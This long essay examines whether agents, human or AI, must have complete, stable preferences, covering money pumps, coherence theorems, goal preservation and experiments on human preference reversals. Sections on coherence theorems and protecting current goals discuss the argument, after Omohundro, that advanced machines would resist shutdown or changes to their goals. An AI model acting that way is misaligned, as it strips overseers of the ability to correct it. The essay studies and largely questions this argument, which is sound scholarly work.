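At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and could not get her anything better than the album. Being cautious, she accepts the third. At the second offer she is then choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with the egg minus $2 and could not get her anything better than the egg minus $1. She therefore accepts the first offer, paying $1 for an egg she already owned.

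Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. A woman who has refused the album won't then accept the album minus $1, so she can refuse everything and keep the egg. Gustafsson would object that the album is no longer available at the fourth offer, and that her earlier refusal gives her no reason to favour the egg. This objection may show that rationality doesn't require her to follow the rule. But Thornley is asking whether capable machines will end up with complete preferences, and for that question it is enough that a machine could follow the rule and never lose by it.

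Other objections concern what an agent can know. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences do better if they commit in advance to a way of filling them. In the comments, Wentworth points out that Thornley's defence relies on knowing which trades will come up, which real agents seldom do. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain trade as a lottery. Suppose that if she gives up the egg for the album, there is a 50 per cent chance she will be offered the egg plus a dollar, which she would accept. She is then swapping the egg for an even chance of the album or the egg plus a dollar. She can still lose out through an offer she had no idea might come, just as anyone can lose out by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

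A commenter there asks whether the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, since each refusal restricts later choices. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that agents using a refined version of the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about the future. Petersen also shows that gaps in the agent's preferences close only if options turn up that the agent had not been aware of, and that some gaps always remain even then. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay without concluding that it prefers hay to water.

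One reason to favor complete preferences doesn't depend on the threat of losing money to a money pump. Suppose someone can't compare three apples with one apple and one orange, or three oranges with one of each. A coin toss between three apples and three oranges gives 1.5 of each fruit on average, so the usual theory of incomplete preferences ranks it above one of each for certain. Yet however the coin lands, this person will not prefer the result to the sure option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids such preferences and proves that it conflicts with independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, when preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete. Anyone who accepts such incompleteness must therefore reject either independence or the new axiom, though both are plausible.

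### The missing theorem

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to predict how advanced machines will behave. These theorems are supposed to show that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that capable machines will avoid such strategies, so they will maximise expected utility, and will probably also seek resources and resist being shut down.

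Thornley claims that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to expected utility and isn't about losses. The complete class theorem from statistics concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are not theorems, because they depend on debatable premises such as Gustafsson's view that past options are irrelevant. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also presuppose completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that can keep its preferences incomplete without loss.

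One commenter objected that the theorems are real and relevant, and that hardly anyone had claimed more for them. This objection is partly about the word "coherence", and it doesn't refute Thornley's main point, since we can't use a theorem that assumes completeness to determine whether a machine's preferences will be complete.

A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), looks for a counterexample that doesn't rely on gaps. In its example, you can either decline to play a game or pick a whole number. You lose if you pick the hidden number and win if you pick any other. Declining isn't dominated, because any number you pick could be the hidden one. But no expected-utility maximiser would decline. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number has less than a one-in-two-million chance of being the hidden one. Picking that number is worth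 the risk even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. The example depends on an infinite set of possibilities, and the post leaves open whether the claim holds for games of limited length.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews this dispute and concludes that rationality doesn't require coherence. It adds that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better by other means. The argument against loops in a preference ranking is much stronger than the argument against gaps, and a ranking with gaps can still be stable.

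### Preferences that change

Gustafsson's agents keep the same preferences from the first offer to the last. An agent whose preferences change can lose money even if it has a proper ordering at every moment. Suppose it owns A, prefers A to B today, and knows that it will prefer B to A tomorrow. A trader plans to offer it B in exchange for A tomorrow, but will stay away if it pays him a euro today. The agent foresees that it would accept the trade. Today it prefers A minus a euro to B, so it pays, though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing to pay today and refusing to trade tomorrow.

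This payment looks less foolish than the professor's, because the agent today and the agent tomorrow want different things. Two people with opposed preferences may spend money to obstruct each other without either being irrational. To call the agent irrational, we need the further premise that a person's earlier and later selves ought to act as a single agent.

The economist Robert Strotz studied such reversals in the 1950s. Suppose a saver values a sum by dividing it by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Today she values 100 euros in 30 days at 100/31, or 3.23, and 110 euros in 31 days at 110/32, or 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the same formula gives 100 for the smaller sum and 55 for the larger, so she takes the 100 euros. Strotz showed that someone who discounts by delay avoids such reversals only if each extra day reduces the value by the same percentage.

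Now let a bank offer today to guarantee her 108 euros on day 31. What she does depends on how she plans:

- A naive chooser picks the best plan and ignores the risk that she will abandon it. She turns the bank down, intending to wait for 110, and takes 100 on day 30.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices. She knows that without the guarantee she will take the 100, so she accepts the 108, which is worth 3.38 to her today.
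- A resolute chooser turns the bank down and sticks to her plan, so she gets 110.

Judged by today's preferences, the resolute chooser does best, but on day 30 she has to turn down 100 euros she would rather have. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as defences against money pumps. He thinks she is irrational if she acts against her preference at the moment of choice, and that if she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has conceded that the old ones were defective. Strotz recommended the sophisticated approach, which is to commit yourself if you can and otherwise choose the best plan you will actually follow.

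The saver would probably agree on reflection that one of her two attitudes is a weakness, but the Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) would not. He is a young socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. If he does ask in middle age, both versions of him may have complete, transitive preferences and know all the relevant facts, so his wife cannot use the axioms or the money pumps to decide which of them to obey.

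Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a decision-maker use a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Suppose giving the land away has a utility of 10 for the young nobleman and 0 for his older self, while keeping it has a utility of 0 for the young man and 6 for the older one. With equal weights, giving it away wins by 5 to 3. If the young man's weight falls to 0.3 and the older man's rises to 0.7, keeping it wins by 4.2 to 3. The proposal needs a common utility scale for the two selves, which their preferences alone can't supply. If we double the older man's utilities, his ranking stays the same, but with equal weights keeping the land now wins by 6 to 5. And if each self gives itself the most weight, the nobleman may still reverse his decision when he grows older.

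### Protecting current goals

The young nobleman takes steps against his own future preferences. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced machines would do the same, because a machine would judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. If a machine that values books were changed to enjoy burning them, it would later destroy what it currently values, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

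The argument requires one strict preference rather than a complete utility function, so it doesn't depend on how the dispute over coherence theorems is resolved. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason not to become an agent that would choose Y, provided it cares about what happens after the change. A system that cares only about answering the present question well has no reason to object if its developers retrain it tomorrow. The agent must also judge the change by its present preferences alone, whereas someone who follows Pettigrew might give weight to those of the future self. Finally, it must foresee how the change would affect its choices and be able to prevent it without giving up too much else it values, and it must not care more about letting its owners correct it than about keeping its preference. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge because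 it would deter opponents who could see it. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models meet these conditions.

An agent may have no reason to protect its preferential gaps. In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley considers an agent that has no preference between X and Y but has a chance to acquire one. If it comes to prefer X, it will choose X, and it currently has no objection to that. This is a problem for Thornley because he hopes to build machines that let people shut them down, and his design depends on lasting preferential gaps. The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson argues that such agents would often want to keep their gaps, because closing one can lead to choices among other options that are bad by the agent's current preferences.

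## Can any behaviour be described as following a stable ordering?

Sen used a dinner guest much like Erna, who politely leaves the last apple, to question whether choices can be inconsistent in themselves. His guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but takes nothing when it holds one. This violates alpha because he chooses an apple when the options are this apple, another apple or nothing, but rejects the same apple when the other one is removed.

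As with Erna, the violation disappears once "the last apple" counts as a separate option, because that option isn't on the long menu and so alpha no longer applies.

Luce and Raiffa (1957) describe a diner who shows the same pattern for a different reason. He orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. The longer menu changed his beliefs about the steak but not his taste in food. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". To judge whether choices are consistent, we need to know something besides the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

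### Which redescriptions are legitimate?

If we may always split an option in two, no loop of choices can count against an agent. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. He explains that staying home looks cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. So he distinguishes "home instead of Rome" from "home instead of mountaineering", and his ranking becomes

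home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

The loop is gone, but anybody with a loop could do the same, and transitivity would then forbid nothing.

Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. We can treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we can allow any distinction, but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. Under either rule, Maurice has a transitive ranking only if it is rational to mind looking like a coward. The dinner guest easily meets the same standard, because politeness is a good reason to leave the last apple.

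Broome's rules contradict a view that goes back to David Hume, that a preference can be irrational only if it conflicts with other preferences, because the rules require someone to decide which differences are worth caring about. James Dreier proposed asking the agent instead. If Maurice would rather have "home instead of Rome" than mountaineering, he really does care about what he is turning down, and his loop is excusable. If he merely failed to notice the loop, he is irrational.

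Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed home. Her reason seems as good as his, but nothing in it suggests that she would rank any kind of staying home above mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test. In practice, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome" either, because once mountaineering is on offer, it is one of the things he turns down by staying home. Only his answer to a hypothetical question could show how he ranks the two, and that answer would be a stated preference.

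Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of everything relevant to the agent, but provides no way to check whether that description is right. A researcher who tests a language model has the same problem. If the model chooses differently when the options swap places, it violates a ranking of the options, but not a ranking that treats the same option listed first and listed second as two different options.

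### Utility 1 for whatever the agent does

We can carry redescription to its limit and treat every action in every situation as a separate option. Let h be the whole history up to the present and a an action the agent could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then gets 1 at every step, and no other behaviour does better. This works for any deterministic policy. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine gets 1 for the 20-euro bottle when the list also has a 10-euro one, and 1 for the 30-euro bottle when the 10-euro one is missing. If the agent could prolong its existence by deviating from its policy, it could collect more 1s later, so the function must give it 0 at every step after its first deviation. For an agent that acts at random, a constant function is enough.

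In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against the argument that capable machines will maximise expected utility and will therefore seek resources and resist being shut down. He objected that maximising utility does not imply pursuing goals. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each of its twitches, and a program that always picks the option labelled "A" maximises a function that rewards those picks. Neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of consistently doing whatever makes some favoured outcome more likely. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we cannot predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises one.

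Shah didn't claim that goal-directed machines are unlikely. People may well build them on purpose, or train them in environments that reward results, where a policy that runs in circles scores badly. But this expectation rests on what engineers do and how training works, and coherence theorems don't establish either.

A defender of the original argument can reply that utility was never meant to be assigned to twitches. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, therefore considers two things that could count as outcomes: states of the world at one moment, and whole courses of events from beginning to end. In his example, an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are momentary states, the agent has lost $150, because it ends up where it began. But it may have got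 what it wanted if outcomes are whole courses of events, since it could prefer making the round trip to staying put.

Defining preferences over momentary states seems to make the traveller incoherent, as intended, but Ngo finds difficulties with this too. It excludes some sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, but the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. The traveller also doesn't return to quite the same state, since he is older and remembers the trip. No theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about such details, so we can call him incoherent only if we ignore them, as people normally would. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the general point. I think he is right that whether behaviour counts as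 incoherent depends on a human judgement about which differences matter.

### Preferences inside the agent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts the construction but thinks Shah's readers conclude too much from it. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour completely, it may make some behaviours much more likely than others. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer who invents a utility function that makes the agent's behaviour look coherent hasn't shown that the agent has that utility function.

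She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could say that the program likes this sequence of purchases. But suppose the program has internal preferences for gym access and for money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own preferences, and if it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so. Its makers have a similar reason to change it.

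Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent close to where it started. If it sometimes trades as many as fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade more than ten, it will more probably settle on a rate of about twelve than come to value its exact past sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort, so it will push harder towards whatever it wants. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that evolution has left people with plenty of inconsistencies. The pressure also need not make preferences stable across contexts. An agent that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is coherent, so it has no internal pressure to adopt a single rate.

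In the discussion under Grace's post, Ngo objects that she hasn't said what an internal preference is. The closest she comes to a definition is a tendency to produce certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again describes behaviour. In the same discussion, Shah and Grace both accept that an agent with some weak or conflicting goals has a reason to become more consistent, but Shah doubts the earlier step from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

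### Value only at the end

Wentworth and Lorell, who defended complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*, have also proved a small theorem showing how the claim that an agent follows a stable ordering can rule out some behaviour. In their setting, an agent moves between states one step at a time, nothing is random, and only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot can move to any room at every step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have gone to the hall, so its choice is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. If it starts in the hall, the same reasoning implies that the hall is at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only under a utility function that values all rooms equally. A robot that heads for the kitchen from everywhere, by contrast,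 is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the other rooms.

The general proof works backwards from the final states. An intermediate state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose that at one time step the agent moves to A rather than B from one place, and to B rather than A from another. If the agent is optimal, A and B must be worth the same, so the final state it reaches from A must be as good as the one it reaches from B. If chains of these equalities link all the final states, only a constant utility function makes the behaviour optimal. Otherwise, some non-constant function does too. For example, a robot that stays in the kitchen or the hall but always leaves the cellar is optimal under a function that assigns equal utility to the kitchen and the hall and less to the cellar.

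The theorem's restrictions disappear if the robot may also receive value along the way, because a large enough reward for each step it actually takes makes any behaviour optimal. The result also depends on describing final states by room alone. If "in the kitchen, having never left it" and "in the kitchen, having come from the hall" count as different states, the robot that stays put can be maximising a function that assigns 1 to never having moved. The theorem makes a claim about behaviour testable only once somebody has fixed what counts as the same outcome.

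### Goals and errors

Even when the outcomes are fixed, different preferences can explain the same behaviour. A chess player who gives away her queen and loses may want to win and have blundered, may want to lose and have played well, or may not care about the result and have moved out of habit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits the agent if p(R) is the policy we observe.

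Many pairs of planner and reward function fit any given policy. A perfectly rational planner fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. A planner that always minimises reward fits if we reverse the sign of that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy fits with any reward, including 0 everywhere. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish these pairs, since they all produce the same behaviour in every situation.

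Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations available, because each needs little more than a description of the policy itself. A realistic account of a person's aims and characteristic mistakes contains additional information, so it will probably be longer, and choosing the simplest explanation would then miss it. To separate goals from errors, we need assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't supply them. For example, when a model favours the option listed first, its choices alone don't show whether it answers in a biased way or prefers first-listed options. A researcher who calls the pattern a bias has assumed that position isn't worth caring about, which is reasonable but should be stated.

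### One ranking or one for each context

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks the important question is whether treating a system as a utility maximiser is useful. A utility function that merely lists what the agent does is useless because we have to know the behaviour before we can write the function down, so it predicts nothing new. An ordinary ranking is useful because scores for 50 outcomes predict the agent's choice in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

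This suggests a test of stability that the trivial construction can't pass. The researcher first fixes the list of outcomes and decides which differences in wording, order, task or persona don't create a new outcome. He then collects choices in several contexts and sets some of them aside. On the rest he fits two models. One gives each outcome a single score for all contexts, and the other gives it a separate score in each. With 50 outcomes and 5 contexts, that is 50 scores against 250. (Since only gaps between scores matter, 49 and 245 of them are free.)

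The larger model always matches the choices used to fit it at least as well as the smaller one does, because setting its five lists of scores equal gives the smaller model. It has no such guaranteed advantage on the choices set aside, because its extra scores may have captured only noise. Suppose the single ranking predicts 88 per cent of these choices and the separate rankings predict 89 per cent. One ordering then describes the agent almost as well as five, and we can call it stable over those contexts. If the figures are 65 and 89 per cent, the agent has a usable ordering in each context but no common one. If both figures are 52 per cent, they match only because neither model has captured an ordering. To show a stable ordering, the single ranking therefore has to predict well, and about as well as the separate rankings.

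A context can also make an agent's answers noisier without changing its preferences. In a Bradley-Terry model, the extra noise shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same factor. Separate rankings would then predict the choice probabilities better even though the order of the outcomes stays the same. The researcher can allow for this by giving the single ranking one multiplier per context, which adds at most five numbers to the 50.

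The test still depends on the list of outcomes. If the researcher counts "the last apple" as just an apple, the polite guest's preferences will look unstable. But he has to decide how to count outcomes before he sees the choices, so he can't rescue a failed prediction afterwards by splitting an outcome in two.

### A stable rule with changing preferences

An agent that fails this test may still be following a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) explain preferences by the properties of options. In a given context, only some of these properties motivate the agent. It prefers X to Y in that context if X's motivating properties form a higher-ranked bundle than Y's.

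Context can enter this account in two ways. First, the agent may always care about the same properties, one of which depends on the menu, such as being the last apple. The polite guest is like this, and redescribing his options gives him one stable ranking. Second, the context may change which properties motivate the agent. The hypothetical assistant prefers fixing a program to writing a poem, but reverses this order when it speaks as a poet. Perhaps usefulness motivates it under the default persona and beauty motivates it as a poet. If so, its preferences between the same two tasks change, even though the same rule produces them under both personas.

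A rule in which context determines which properties motivate the agent can be simpler than a single ranking. Suppose four properties describe all 50 outcomes, and the agent scores each outcome by adding the weights of whichever of its properties count in the current context. With five contexts, the rule needs four weights and 20 yes-or-no entries recording which properties count in each context. These 24 numbers are fewer than the 50 scores of one fixed ordering, and the rule may correctly predict choices that the ordering gets wrong.

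The account risks becoming trivial again if the researcher may add properties, or switch them on and off, after seeing the choices. To guard against this, he can test the rule in a sixth context, such as having the assistant speak as a tax inspector. He should say beforehand which properties will motivate the assistant and what it will choose. Five separate rankings can't be used to predict the choices of an untried persona. If the rule predicts the tax inspector's choices correctly, the researcher has found something that stays the same while the preferences change.

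## How stable are human preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce loops in people's choices with five gambles. Gamble A paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and won slightly more often, down to E, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. When choosing between A and E, they would notice the difference and take the better odds. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

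Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times and played some of the chosen gambles for money. If we count a gamble as preferred when a student chose it more than half the time, six of the eight had preferences that formed a loop, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. One student chose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 85 per cent, C over D 80 per cent and D over E 85 per cent, but A over E only 15 per cent. Another described the rule accurately in an interview but doubted that it could lead to intransitive choices.

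The loops depended on differences in probability small enough to ignore. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled those differences.

### Loops or changes of mind?

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of preferences* that these data are weak evidence against transitivity. As with the agent that switched among three rankings, a loop in someone's majority choices may mean only that their ranking changes between choices. Such a person still can't produce just any pattern. Someone who ranks X above Y 90 per cent of the time, and Y above Z 90 per cent of the time, must do both at least 80 per cent of the time, and so must choose X over Z at least that often. In general,

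P(X over Z) ≥ P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − 1.

With five gambles there are 20 conditions of this kind, and a mixture of rankings can explain the choice proportions if and only if all 20 hold. The student above chose A over D 45 per cent of the time and D over E 85 per cent, so they should have chosen A over E at least 30 per cent of the time, or 6 times in 20, but did so only 3 times. The student broke six conditions in all, but someone with changing rankings could easily break them by that much by chance in 20 repetitions (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from the model.

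Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment on 18 unscreened students, with prizes adjusted for inflation and two further sets of gambles. Only one student's choices departed significantly from the model, and they did so in both sets of cash gambles.

This defence of transitivity allows preferences to be quite unstable. The mixture model lets people change their ranking between any two answers, so someone could pass the test after changing their mind hundreds of times. The model is also compatible with much of the evidence against transitivity. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* reviews six replications of Tversky's task and reports many people whose majority choices formed loops in the way his theory predicts. Changing rankings can also produce such loops, but the mixture model doesn't explain why they would run in the predicted direction.

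Other gambles may produce loops more readily. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts, in euros: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three pay 5 on average. In independent draws, the first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with a probability of five in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose in a loop. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) tested lotteries designed around this paradox and found that a loop can be the most common pattern of preference over them.

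### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets with roughly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose a bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately.

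| Experiment | People | Price | Stakes | Choices of the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling | imaginary | 51% | 88% | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | buying | imaginary | 53% | 61% | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | selling | real | 57% | 70% | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, people made every choice and set every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. To encourage honest pricing, the experiment used a roulette wheel to determine an offer for each bet. The person sold the bet if the offer was at least their stated price and otherwise played it, so stating a price other than what the bet was worth to them could only lose them money.

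Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people price bets. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, whose 49 pairs of bets varied a good deal, supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts people could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

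Random mistakes around a stable preference do not easily explain these results. Let p be the share of comparisons in which someone prefers the safer bet, and r the probability that they mistakenly choose the other one. People then choose the safer bet with frequency p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. If r is below one half, this frequency is above one half exactly when p is. The same holds for prices, with their own error rate, so choices and prices should favour the same type of bet. In all three experiments they favour opposite types. The choices in the first experiment were so evenly split that they could fit the error theory if participants had chosen at random. But participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong").

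In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that people had been careless because nothing was at stake. But of the people who chose the safer bet, 56 per cent priced the long shot higher when the stakes were imaginary, and 70 per cent did so when they were real.

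*Preference Reversals* (2010) agrees that stable preferences with simple errors don't explain the original pattern, and that incentives hardly changed the overall rate of reversals. But it argues that incentives changed the pattern, and that stable preferences with errors can explain the results when people have a reason to answer truthfully. Collins and James (2015) combine random choice with an effect of how people respond. Such an account can fit the data well, but it is no longer a theory of error alone, because it makes answers depend predictably on the question.

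### Wording and arbitrary numbers

In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman told 152 students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other students chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option.

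Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have reversed their own answer. Still, as with the bets, random error can't explain the difference, because it can pull a majority towards one half but can't turn it into a minority. Kahneman and Tversky also reported that the effect survives when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. After rereading the problems, these people typically still wanted the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, but also wanted to be consistent.

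One objection is that the versions of the disease problem may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better in the first version. David Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200", but Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons made the same change and still found a large effect. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 framing studies found a reliable effect of moderate size. When 36 groups of participants repeated the disease problem for the Many Labs project in 2014, the effect was about half as large as in the original.

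In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The arbitrary number influenced how much they offered, but their valuations were still orderly relative to each other.

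In a second experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered doing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, so either group's answers alone would have looked like a normal supply curve.

These results have not held up as well as those from the disease problem. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random anchors had very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Arbitrary numbers probably influence some valuations, but the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to the size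 of the effect.

### Consistent budgets and repeated measurements

People look much more orderly in experiments with budgets. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had over a thousand Dutch adults each make 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked with equal probability, would pay out. The average CCEI, which measures how closely a person's choices fit some utility function, was 0.88. Random choices score much lower on budgets of this kind. Participants' scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income and education.

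However, all 25 choices came from one session. A person who was in a cautious mood that day, or who followed an arbitrary rule throughout, could get a perfect score and still choose quite differently a month later. The students whose social security numbers influenced how they priced keyboards might also have done well on a budget test. Researchers have to measure the same people again to find out whether their preferences last.

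*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), by Renato Frey and colleagues, reports results from 1,507 adults who completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were tasks in which people chose between lotteries or played simple games of chance. Others asked people how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. After six months, 109 participants took the measures again. Their self-reports were considerably more stable than their behaviour in the tasks. A general factor extracted mainly from the self-reports correlated at about 0.85 between the two occasions. Results from different tasks also agreed poorly with one another. A later meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, covering many more samples and longer intervals, also finds that self-reports are more stable than tasks.

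A low correlation doesn't prove that people changed. Suppose each person has a fixed willingness to take risks, and a task measures it with random noise that is unrelated from one occasion to the next. The expected correlation between the two occasions is then

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5, although nobody's preferences have changed. Averaging four equally noisy tasks on each occasion cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 0.8. This may explain some of the advantage of self-reports, since a person answering "How willing are you to take risks?" can draw on years of experience, whereas a lottery task records a few decisions. But people may also repeat a description of themselves that has little to do with how they would choose.

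Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch concludes in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018) that risk preferences are moderately stable but not constant. People become less willing to take risks with age, and economic crises or natural disasters can shift their preferences. Fear and stress can also temporarily change how much risk they take. She compares risk preference to a personality trait, since a whole population can become more cautious while its members keep their positions relative to one another. Correlations between measurements taken at different times capture only the stability of these relative positions. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, but many people would choose differently.

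### Constructed, discovered or measured with error

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) interprets the reversals generally as a sign that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult, so they work out an answer when asked, using whatever method the question suggests. Being asked for a price makes them think of amounts of money, while being asked to choose makes them compare chances. On this view, both answers are genuine rather than distorted reports of a true preference. The second bet experiment supports this interpretation most specifically, because the prizes affected only the prices people gave and the possible losses affected only their choices.

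Plott came to a different conclusion from the experiments that he and Grether had hoped would make the reversals disappear. His discovered preference hypothesis of 1996 holds that people have stable preferences but don't know them well in unfamiliar situations. Their first choices are impulsive, and they find out what they want through practice, incentives and feedback. The hypothesis is consistent with the failure of incentives to remove the reversals in 1979, because incentives alone would not be enough for people to discover their preferences. It predicts that the reversals will fade with experience.

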